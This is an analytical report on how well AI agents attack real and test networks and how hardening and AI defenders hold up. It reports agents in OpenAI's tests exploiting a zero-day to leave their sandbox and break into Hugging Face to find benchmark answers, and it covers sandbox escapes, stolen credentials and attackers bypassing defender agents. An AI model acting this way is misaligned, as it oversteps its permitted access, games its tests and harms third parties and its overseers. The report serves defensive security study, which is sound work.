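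The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to reach the third. The earliest incident dates from April, so one victim may have gone about three months without knowing. Anthropic didn't notice the incidents either until a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. The registry's automatic security system did remove the malicious package.

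### Hugging Face

The disclosure concerned Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face has a security team and monitors its systems, so it should have been reasonably safe if AI agents broke into only neglected networks.

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how agents began to look for the answers elsewhere. They had no internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and they left one another messages there. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. From 8 July, agents used a zero-day vulnerability in that service to reach the internet.

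The agents chose Hugging Face themselves, having inferred that it might host the answers. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The next day an agent uploaded a specially prepared dataset that caused Hugging Face's processing software to disclose internal files, including production credentials. A second flaw in the same processing system let agents run their own commands. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), also identifies these two flaws as the ways in.

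A third organisation's lapse helped the agents: they worked from a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service, had put online without requiring a login. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the customer had left it open for anyone on the internet to run code.

Once inside, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, by OpenAI's count. In under 13 hours they went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one). The damage was small compared with the access. Hugging Face's timeline lists five datasets, apparently related to the tests, as the only customer content the agents opened, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

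The agents got in through previously unknown flaws (zero-days) but spread through ordinary mistakes. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, singles out a setup error that gave a shared credential full administrator rights, opening several clusters at once. noze considers that error more damaging than the zero-days. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise finds the speed and autonomy new but the techniques familiar.

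OpenAI concludes that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", though Hugging Face was only partly hardened. It could not have patched flaws it didn't know about, but it had a shared credential with too much access, and software that handled strangers' files could read production secrets. Some of its restrictions did hold. When a GPT-5.6 agent that got in through the same flaw tried to reach the wider cluster's secrets, the system blocked the attempt.

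Still, the case shows that well-maintained systems can fall too. A company with security staff and working detection lost control of several clusters, and the first step did not rely on a missed patch. Security posture matters even so, since with better-separated credentials the agents might have got no further than a few workers.

Hugging Face was also an unusual target. Its business is to accept and process files from anyone, so it can't close off that route the way the surveyors could close an administration page. The attackers were just as unusual. Many agents shared what they found, some had much larger budgets than OpenAI's customers get, and the main model's training had rewarded persistence. An agent in one test could start from credentials that an agent in another had stolen, whereas AISI's ten attempts on a range are independent of each other.

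The agents behaved very differently from the FortiGate attacker, who left when a network proved difficult. They were looking for particular answers and treated Hugging Face as the only source, so weaker targets elsewhere were useful only for reaching it. The attacker's goal seems to explain the difference better than whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Anthropic's research model, which only needed something that looked like a flag, did go through thousands of alternatives.

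Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It credits the language models that sort through its security alerts with exposing the attack by finding links between signals. According to noze, several security systems had flagged activity earlier, but nobody connected the warnings or raised their priority in time. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that the early probes were individually too minor to escalate. The agents spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

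OpenAI took longer to find out what its own agents were doing. A monitoring tool flagged their activity inside its research network on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that somebody had administrator control of the package service, took it offline, and let the tests resume two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. It connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about something else.

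That alert came from another intrusion, into OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, agents there used an operating-system flaw that was already public to gain full control of a machine, then moved through the connected environment. A separate group of agents got back into the package service with a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in readable storage. The network where OpenAI was testing some of the world's most capable attacking agents therefore contained a known, unfixed flaw and stolen keys that agents could read.

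### How cases come to light

These cases became known for reasons that had little to do with how well the attacks worked. The FortiGate attacker was careless with files, Anthropic had kept transcripts of its tests and had a reason to search them, and Hugging Face had people and software looking for intruders. A careful criminal who ran an open-weight model on private hardware, against a firm where nobody reads the logs, would have left none of these traces. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and victims with good monitoring. The two victims who were unaware of the intrusions in Anthropic's tests suggest that undetected intrusions exist, but two organisations are too few to show how common they are.

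Failed attacks are also missing from the public record. A firm that blocks a login attempt or ignores a scan has no reason to publish anything, and usually can't tell whether an AI was behind it. We therefore can't calculate a success rate from public cases. Six intrusions in 141,006 runs is not a success rate, because in nearly all of those runs the model had no reason to leave the exercise. One break-in among 9,000 scanned targets is not a success rate either, because a scan is much less than a full attack and the model was looking for only one way to finish its task.

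The annual reports have a similar problem. Mandiant and Unit 42 count only the organisations that called them in, which had to know about the intrusion and be able to pay for help. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the victim detected the breach internally in 52% of Mandiant's cases. In most of the others, someone outside the organisation presumably told the victim. The annual reports therefore leave out organisations that never learned of an intrusion, and they probably include few small firms like the surveyors.

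Victims also can't easily tell from their logs that an attacker used AI. Amazon recognised it from the style of the attacker's code and from plans the models had written, both of which were on the attacker's server. To an affected company, the entry would have looked like ordinary password guessing. Hugging Face could tell from the pattern of activity that the attackers were autonomous agents, but said in its first statement that it didn't know which model they ran on.

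These cases show that agents can get into real organisations without being given access, sometimes with very simple techniques. One well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen, however it came to light. Estimating how often agents would succeed requires a list of every target an attacker tried, including the failures. Amazon came closest to having such a list, because the attacker kept notes on failures, but its account doesn't include the number of devices the attacker tried and failed to enter.

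## Hardened systems: when there are fewer weaknesses to use

The intruder at the surveyors' office needed several lapses in a row, and fixing any one of them could have stopped the attack. If the contractor had given each laptop its own password, that attack would have stalled early despite the other lapses. But an agent that finds one route blocked will look for another, so its success depends on how many routes are left.

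### How closing weaknesses removes paths

Suppose a network has 20 possible routes from the foothold to the domain controller. Each route needs four weaknesses, and each weakness independently has a 50% chance of being present. Any one route has a 1 in 16 chance of being open, and the chance that at least one of the 20 is open is about 72%. If the organisation halves the chance of each weakness being present, to 25%, a single route has a 1 in 256 chance of being open, and the chance of at least one open route falls to about 8%. Partial hardening can help a lot because an attacker needs every weakness on a route.

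Attack routes through real networks overlap. A shared administrator password may be part of most of them, so changing it closes many at once, while a month spent fixing minor flaws might leave one complete route open. Routes can also reopen. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes a set of tests on real products, gives examples of small changes that can create or remove a route, such as enabling a service or adding a browser extension.

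If a network has no known weaknesses left, a larger token budget helps only an agent that can find a zero-day and build an exploit for it. How well hardening works against an agent therefore depends on whether the agent can do this and how many tokens it needs.

### Mythos Preview with fewer flaws to use

A test in the Mythos Preview system card shows how much removing a few weaknesses can achieve. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that an older model had found in the Firefox browser, and asked it to turn one into an exploit that runs the attacker's own code. Almost every success in the 250 trials relied on the same two bugs, even when the model started from a different crash. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter, reports that when Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, full code execution fell from 72.4% of trials to 4.4%, while the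 share with at least partial control stayed about the same (84.0% and then 85.2%).

Fixing two bugs would thus have prevented about 94% of the complete exploits. At the remaining 4.4% success rate, an attacker would still have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in 16 independent tries. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer, so even a full success would not have taken over an ordinary user's machine.

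Outside testers also tried an early version of Mythos Preview in sandboxes with no known flaw to use. A sandbox is an environment built to keep a program from getting out. According to Anthropic, the model was very good at escaping when it could use a known vulnerability or a configuration error, but it failed to find any new exploit in "a properly configured sandbox with modern patches".

This is encouraging for defenders, because the same model did well against known weaknesses and failed when there were none. But a sandbox is a single, carefully built barrier, whereas an enterprise network is many machines that people change every week. Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The system card also describes an earlier version that escaped a secured sandbox when a simulated user told it to, and used a multi-step exploit to reach the open internet from a system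 meant to connect to only a few services. That exploit may have relied on a setup error rather than a new flaw. If so, it shows how hard it is to know that a system is properly configured before someone attacks it.

The failed escape also predates Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, released later in 2026, which Anthropic describes as stronger in cybersecurity than any of its earlier models.

### The same tasks with controls off and on

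Most tests compare different models on the same system. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares the same system with and without security controls, which measures the effect of hardening more directly. The benchmark, published in September by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers persistence, meaning keeping a foothold rather than gaining one.

An intruder that hasn't set up a way back in can easily lose its foothold, for example when the bookkeeper changes her password or the contractor restarts a laptop. In the benchmark, the agent starts with limited access to a compromised machine and tries to make that access permanent. The test software then revokes the agent's original credentials, restarts services or the whole machine, and checks whether the agent still has access. An attempt counts as a success only if the machine's legitimate services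 also still work. The agent has three attempts at each task and needs to succeed in one.

Chen and colleagues ran a second version of 128 of the tasks with native security controls, which are protections built into the operating system or the software itself. Some reject programs without an approved digital signature, some isolate programs from one another, and some restrict what a group of machines will run or whose certificates it accepts.

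| Agent's model | Successes, controls off | Successes, controls on | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 of 128 (40.6%) | 17 of 128 (13.3%) | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 52 of 128 (40.6%) | 14 of 128 (10.9%) | 73% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 of 128 (34.4%) | 13 of 128 (10.2%) | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 of 128 (33.6%) | 11 of 128 (8.6%) | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24 of 128 (18.8%) | 7 of 128 (5.5%) | 71% |

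With the controls on, each agent lost between two thirds and three quarters of its successes. Kimi K2.6 had the smallest drop in percentage points, but it had fewer successes to lose. The ranking of the agents under the controls is uncertain, since a difference of 17 to 11 could easily be due to chance. The effect of the controls is much too large to be due to chance.

The controls that Chen and colleagues call "active defenses" count as hardening here, because someone sets them up in advance and nobody watches the agent or reacts to it. The benchmark therefore shows what configuration can do without monitoring.

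### Refusals that look like errors

Part of the drop comes from how the agents handled being blocked. An ordinary error and a policy refusal can look alike to an agent, because both appear as a line of text after a failed command. The agent can fix an ordinary error, such as a wrong file name, by correcting the command, but it can't fix a policy refusal this way because the rule forbids the action however the agent phrases it.

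Chen and colleagues found that agents often treated refusals as ordinary errors. The agents mostly repeated the blocked command with small changes until the attempt ended, rather than testing what the rule allowed or finding another way to keep their access. This used up turns they needed, because each attempt was limited to 40. The controls also did not indicate how to fix the problem.

Agents depended on feedback in a similar way in the full benchmark of 203 tasks, which was run without the added controls. Average success was between 40% and 47.5% in four of its seven groups of methods, but only 19.2% and 16.3% in two groups where the effect is delayed or indirect. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents did better in the four groups because they could see at once whether something had worked. Agents also often wrote a valid configuration file but didn't get the system to adopt it. GLM-5.2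 produced valid files in 58.6% of tasks and got them registered in only 43.3%.

Misreading refusals is probably a temporary weakness. Better training or a few added instructions might teach an agent to recognise a refusal, and some of the agents already disabled a control. The newer models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range formed and tested hypotheses about unfamiliar services, which is roughly what these agents failed to do. The protection from the controls themselves should last longer, because an agent that understands a rule against unsigned programs still has to find a way around it.

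The benchmark doesn't test whether an attacker can get in or move between machines with the controls on, so 13.3% isn't the chance of a successful attack on a hardened network. An attacker needs persistence only if the attack takes longer than its initial access lasts. GPT-6.2 Astra usually finished Zero Energy within a day, and an agent that fast could finish an attack on the surveyors' office long before the contractor's next monthly visit.

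### Real products with no planted flaw

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 after work with OpenAI, tests the harder case, in which an agent has to find its own way into a real product. The main test uses Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, which involve current phones, browsers, databases and other products. Irregular says it keeps the protections that make these products hard to attack in practice, wherever the test setup allows. It plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and proves success by retrieving a hidden value. Some challenges use an older version with a known flaw, so a solved challenge doesn't always mean the model found a zero-day.

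GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none | none |

The difficulty levels are less reliable than their names suggest. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best of all on Hard. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model tries it, based on factors such as how closely experts have examined the software and how many steps an attack would probably need. Because the challenges have no planted flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard the easiest attack is, or whether one exists. Irregular acknowledges that individual predictions can be wrong and recommends judging a model by its results on the whole set.

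OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports only seven Elite challenges, all of which GPT-6 Astra failed. If they were no harder than the Hard challenges, the model would have had about a 3% chance of failing all seven, so they probably are harder. But seven failures are still compatible with a true success rate as high as 41%, so they don't prove that the model can't solve Elite challenges.

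The flaws GPT-6 Astra found along the way may matter more than its score. Irregular reports several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had not found. One was a memory-corruption flaw (a mistake in how a program handles its memory) in the newest release of a widely used open-source database. An attacker who could reach the database server over the network could use the flaw to run commands there. If the surveyors' client database ran on that software, it could have been vulnerable even after the contractor installed every available update.

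Two other finds were narrower, because another layer of protection limits what an attacker can do with either new flaw alone. GPT-6 Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, and a real attack would have needed a second flaw to escape it. On an up-to-date phone, the model found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them, but an attacker would first need to have an app on the phone.

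Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", so an organisation can't tell from the report whether its own systems would qualify. The term must mean more than fully patched, because the model succeeded against the newest release of a database and an up-to-date phone. It might refer to the seven Elite challenges or to products with every protection turned on.

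FrontierCyber also tests hardening without defence. Irregular lists alerts, rate limits and monitoring among the features it may add to future challenges. Its other tests cover different parts of an attack:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Multi-stage scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Network attack, average success | 94% | 100% |
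| Finding and exploiting flaws, average success | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion, average success | 51% | 52% |

The average success rate more than doubled in the multi-stage scenarios, which require a model to plan, adapt and recover from failures over a whole operation. The older model was already close to the maximum score in network attack, so the newer model's perfect score doesn't show how much better it is. Evasion hardly changed, which suggests that a model can get much better at attacking without improving as much at staying unnoticed. That would help an organisation that has someone watching its network.

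### OpenAI's Critical rating

Irregular reported no success for Astra against fully hardened targets, but OpenAI rated the model Critical, a level it defines by success against hardened targets. The level belongs to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding how dangerous a model's capabilities are and what safeguards they require. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at this level.

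A model can reach Critical by either of two routes:

- **The exploit route.** Without human help, the model can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them.
- **The attack route.** Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of complete cyberattack against hardened targets.

OpenAI had described the level below, High, as covering models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The exploit route to Critical differs mainly in that the model must develop such exploits across many systems and on its own.

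OpenAI relied on the exploit route, though it never says so explicitly. Its *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the rating to the model's ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across "many well-protected systems", which describes that route. The main tests also fit, since they measured whether Astra could break a particular browser and a particular operating system, and neither required an attack on a whole organisation.

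Human experts supervised these tests for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI didn't allow them to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the software's source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies that work on parts of the problem. After 29 hours it had an exploit that broke out of the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

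Astra needed up to 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened configuration of the operating system. That exploit works only for an attacker who already has a foothold on the machine, which the browser exploit can provide when somebody opens a malicious page.

Astra broke 10 of 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. These targets were only first layers of protection, with stronger barriers behind them in real use. In a separate test of taking programs apart without their source code, Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping source code secret may therefore be less of an obstacle than the browser test suggests.

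This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in some hardened products, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems and at "all severity levels". OpenAI names one browser and one operating system as examples of the targets in its expert-led tests, and doesn't give a success rate across all the targets it tried. The rest of the claim depends on the smaller tests, Irregular's finds and OpenAI's judgement. Because the rating requires stronger safeguards, a cautious company could reasonably apply it before it had proven every part of the definition.

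### Whether the two statements conflict

The two statements don't contradict each other. Irregular reports that Astra had no success against fully hardened targets in its tests, and OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded against particular hardened products in separate tests. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026), written for the software security company Socket, Gooding warns against conflating the two evaluations. The working conditions may also have differed considerably. Astra had no access to the public internet in Irregular's tests, whereas OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 subagents.

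It is unclear whether Irregular would call OpenAI's browser and operating system fully hardened. If it would, Astra can break such targets under some conditions, and Irregular's tests didn't show this. Otherwise, OpenAI's definition of "hardened" is a lower standard than "fully hardened" in Irregular's report. Either way, Irregular's sentence is a poor reason to assume that a well-maintained system is safe, because failures in one set of tests don't cancel successes in another.

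The attack route is a separate question, closer to AISI's April finding. Breaking a browser gives an attacker one machine, but taking over a hardened company also requires lateral movement through a network with few weaknesses. Irregular's multi-stage scenarios and AISI's Zero Energy each test part of that skill. Together they make complete attacks on hardened networks more plausible, but neither shows a model getting in from outside and taking over a whole hardened organisation.

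### What zero-days do to the protection from patching

Patching protects against flaws that somebody has already reported. A flaw may go unnoticed for years after a programmer introduces it. Then someone finds it, the maker learns of it and publishes a fix, and the organisation installs the fix. The surveyors' contractor controls only the last step. If he came every day instead of once a month, he would install fixes sooner, but he could do nothing about an attacker who found a flaw before the maker learned of it.

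Zero-days used to matter less to small firms because finding one took scarce expertise, and there was usually an easier way in. The FortiGate attacker left when they found no known weaknesses. An agent that can find new flaws in a day or two could look for one instead of leaving. Even so, attacking a firm with a weak password will often take less effort than 12 hours of work by dozens of subagents on one piece of software.

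Searching for a zero-day is easier to justify when many organisations use the same software, because an attacker can reuse the discovery. A misconfigured folder at the surveyors' office is useful only against the surveyors, but a zero-day in a popular database may work against everyone who runs it and leaves it within an attacker's reach. A firm too small to justify the search on its own can become a victim because it uses the same product as thousands of others.

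Finding a flaw does not give an attacker a complete attack. The vulnerable part may be switched off, or the attacker may be unable to reach it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into usable building blocks and combine those into complete attack chains. Because an attack takes more than a flaw, the rest of hardening keeps much of its value when patching fails. A firewall rule that keeps laptops away from the database server works even against a flaw nobody has discovered, provided the firewall itself holds. Limited credentials also work against such flaws, and the lack of them let the agents spread so far at Hugging Face.

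Each extra barrier may require an attacker to find another new flaw. If an agent has a 30% chance of getting through each of two independent barriers within its budget, it has a 9% chance of getting through both. Barriers can still fail, and in OpenAI's browser test Astra got through the sandbox as well. But most organisations can add them without knowing what the next flaw will be.

Faster exploit development also makes it riskier to delay patches for known flaws. Anyone can learn a good deal about a flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, tests a similar task. The model gets the flawed and fixed versions of a browser component, the patch and a short description, and must build an exploit. Astra scored 100% over 41 flaws, with five attempts at each. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because the flaws were old enough to appear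 in the training data, and in one task Astra used a different flaw that it recalled. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. It also used two zero-days that nobody had given it.

The US federal agency was still within its patching deadline when attackers compromised its first server, 11 days after the vulnerability was disclosed. If AI agents can build an exploit within hours of a patch's release, even a shorter deadline will leave organisations exposed for part of the time. Patching therefore protects systems less completely than it did, and unpatched systems become easier to attack.

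Defenders can use the same ability. If a model finds a flaw and its user reports it, the software's maker can fix it for every customer. OpenAI and Irregular were reporting the flaws from their Astra tests. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long term, because they can fix bugs before new code is released, but warns that the transition "may be tumultuous". It first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could begin securing important systems before similar models became widely available. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. At launch, according to Gooding, the model would review and patch code but refused more advanced requests, such as building a demonstration exploit.

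These limits give makers time to find and fix flaws, at least until open-weight models have similar abilities. The surveyors benefit from that time only if the fixes reach their machines. A flaw that a model found and the maker patched in September stays open at their office until the contractor's next visit.

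## Defended systems: when someone detects and responds

While a flaw stays open at the surveyors' office, the firm's best remaining protection is the chance that someone will notice an intruder using it, but at the moment nobody would. If someone were watching, an attacker's failed attempts, stolen access and time would all matter more than they do on AISI's ranges.

### What detection costs an attacker

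When an agent's attempt fails on an undefended network, it uses up only tokens. The agent can guess a password thousands of times without making the network harder to attack. On a defended network, every attempt also leaves traces that someone might notice.

The agent in the earlier example gets past an obstacle on 20% of tries. If nobody is watching, it has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten tries, and with enough tries it almost always succeeds. Now suppose a defender misses nine failed tries out of ten, so each failure has a 10% chance of getting the agent thrown out of the network. The agent's chance of success is then 69% with ten tries and 71% with unlimited tries. On a route with five such obstacles, its chance of getting through falls from near certainty to about 19%, however large its token budget is.

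A defender can also take back what the attacker has gained, by disconnecting a machine, ending a session or changing a password. This works only if it removes the access the attacker is relying on. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI defender for companies whose networks also control industrial equipment. In one test, the attacker kept returning with a stolen credential. A defender that followed fixed rules only ended each session, while a version with a language model blocked the credential. At the surveyors' office, disconnecting the bookkeeper's laptop would do little if the attacker already had the password to the other 19.

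The defender also has to be quick. Boboila and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes, and a minimum of 27 seconds, between an attacker's initial access and its move to a second machine. Reaching the final goal usually takes longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, which would give a responder some time if they noticed one of the early steps.

### How far AISI's ranges have got

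AISI's ranges still had no defenders in July 2026. The Zero Energy range, which AISI reported on in December, had automatic protection on its machines. But Help Net Security reports that it had no security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's alerts and decides how to respond. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well on the range's simulated machines.

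The models' success on Zero Energy therefore shows that they can get past some automatic protection, but not what would happen if someone started disconnecting machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. The results also aren't evidence that it couldn't. According to Mathur, AISI considers the need to "avoid or outpace any detection or security team" a remaining barrier for an attacker. The changes he lists for the next version include stronger network isolation but not a team that responds.

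Other researchers have tested agents against responders, nearly always AI ones.

### Guarding one machine or all of them

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put AI defenders into simulated networks while Claude Opus 4.6 attacked. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. In the first tests, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags. Without a defender, it took 67 of 164 flags across eight networks, including every flag in the four smaller ones.

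The researchers then added defenders to two of the networks. They tried a single agent on one machine, a separate agent on every machine, and one central agent with administrator rights over all machines. The defenders ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware.

| Machines guarded | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
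| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One web server | 4 of 6 | 18 of 30 |
| One database | – | 20 of 30 |
| One employee's machine | – | 20 or 21 of 30 |
| All | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The layout of the larger network explains why one guard achieved so little. It has ten web servers, ten employees' machines and ten databases. All ten web servers had the same flaw, and each stored a key that opened an employee's machine. When the network was undefended, the attacker took over all ten servers and then the ten machines behind them, which gave it 20 flags, but it never found the way from there to the databases.

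Guarding one web server therefore kept the attacker out of that server and the employee's machine behind it, but left nine identical ways in. Guarding the database made sense because every route to the other nine databases led through it, but the attacker never got that far, so the test doesn't show whether the guard would have stopped it. On the smaller network, the attacker used the other, identical web server instead of the guarded one and still reached all four databases.

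The surveyors' laptops are interchangeable in the same way. A firm that watches only the bookkeeper's machine can detect an attacker only if the attacker chooses that machine out of the 20.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' scores overstate how well the single guards worked. The researchers credit a defender with every flag the attacker didn't take, so guarding the database counts as 33% prevented. But the attacker also missed a third of the flags with no defender, so the guard prevented nothing. The abstract's claim that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55% holds only for the better arrangements. With a single guard, the attacker still took between 60% and 70% of the flags.

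### Hardening at speed

When defenders covered every machine, the attacker took no flags on either network, with either defending model, or with either separate agents or a central one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give one result for each of these eight combinations, so each may rest on a single session. Zero flags in all eight is still convincing, but the differences between 18, 20 and 21 flags could easily be chance.

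It's less clear that the defenders won by detecting the attacker. They spent the first minutes restricting logins, closing network connections and removing risky permissions. On the small network, the central agent had done this on all six machines within 3 minutes. Without a defender, the attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to take its first flag. Although both sides started together, the defenders had closed the weaknesses before the attacker could use them, and they didn't need to notice an intruder to do that. The surveyors' contractor could have made the same kind of changes a month earlier, if he'd had the time and known what to look for.

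On the larger network, the defenders' firewall rules blocked the attacker and everyone else from every server. The agent guarding one web server even locked itself out of the machine. The scoring counts this as a complete success, although a company whose ten web servers are all offline has already suffered some of the harm an attacker could cause. Chen and colleagues' persistence benchmark had a rule against attackers using the equivalent trick.

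Still, this kind of emergency hardening can be cheap. In the tests, the central Opus 4.6 agent cost $1.31 on the 30-machine network, while 30 separate agents cost $63 and achieved the same result. But a central agent holds administrator credentials for every machine, which makes it as valuable to an attacker as the surveyors' domain controller.

In one trial, the attacker read the defender's instructions on a machine the two shared, took the administrator credentials written there, and got around the defences. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines. After blocked agents started attacking the systems that ran the exercise, the researchers also told the attacker that the defender's machine was off limits. No real attacker would accept such a rule, so these tests probably make AI defenders look safer than they are.

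### Catching an intruder on two larger networks

Detection mattered more in the second set of tests, which used two unpublished ranges that the company CYBER RANGES builds for professional exercises. One models a technology company, and the other models a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker began with little more than the addresses of the externally facing systems. The defender had full documentation, administrator credentials, access to the monitoring software and a 30-minute start. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted the machines that the attacker gained full control of.

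| Network | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
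| Healthcare and government | None, all sessions | about 48 h | all 15, and one more |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

At the technology company, the Opus 4.6 defender changed every password in the domain and blocked thousands of attempts to guess them, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring software. The attacker logged in to that software and found a record of the defender's commands, which included a new administrator password in plain text. The attacker used that password to copy the whole domain's credentials. This was the same kind of lapse as the setup note in the surveyors' shared folder, except that the defender created this one while responding to the attack.

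The researchers say the defender tripled the time the attack took and reduced the number of machines taken over by 45%. Both figures are weaker than they sound. The attacker also ended with six machines in its first undefended session, though crashing workstations held it back. And about four and a half hours into the defended session, it copied the domain's credentials. With these it could have taken over almost any account, so at a real company most of the damage would already have been possible.

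The smaller model detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, and removed malware left over from an earlier intrusion. But it changed no domain passwords, set 66 agents to work mostly on tasks unrelated to the attack, and permanently locked itself out in the fourth hour. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as it had with no defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspect that the model did poorly because they had written its instructions for Opus 4.6 and didn't adapt them. That may be right, but they haven't tested it.

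The healthcare and government network gives the best evidence of a defender catching an attacker. The defender, Opus 4.6, used its half hour to tighten the outer firewalls and remove existing malware. It detected the attacker 32 minutes after the attack began and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker tried to get back in for the next six hours but failed.

However, the attacker did no better against alias2-mini, which had put its firewall rules on its own machine and was watching the wrong part of the network. Existing hardening, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts, stopped the attacker there. Perhaps it would have failed against Opus 4.6 for the same reason. The undefended sessions don't settle this, because the attacker took over only three machines, all firewalls, in the first four hours and needed about 48 hours to finish. Comparing that 48-hour result with seven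 hours of defended play exaggerates the defender's effect.

Each defended condition had only one session, so another run could have gone differently. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, setting off more than 4,000 alerts in the half hour before Opus 4.6 detected it on the second network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their defenders look better at detection than they would be against a quieter intruder. It is hard to say how long defenders will keep this advantage, though Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

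They also argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve, because the improvements help both attackers and defenders. This is a prediction, since all their defended sessions used the same attacking model. The alias2-mini results are a reason for caution, because a model can be good at closing known weaknesses but poor at deciding how to respond to an intruder.

### When the attacker can change its plan

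*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study from Zhejiang University of Technology in China, has far more repetitions. It tested four attacking systems on five tasks, such as stealing credentials or moving to a second server. Each system attempted each task 20 times against each of three defenders, so every figure below comes from 100 runs.

| Attacking system | Weak defender | Medium defender | Strong defender |
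|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT, the researchers' own | 94% | 77% | 52% |
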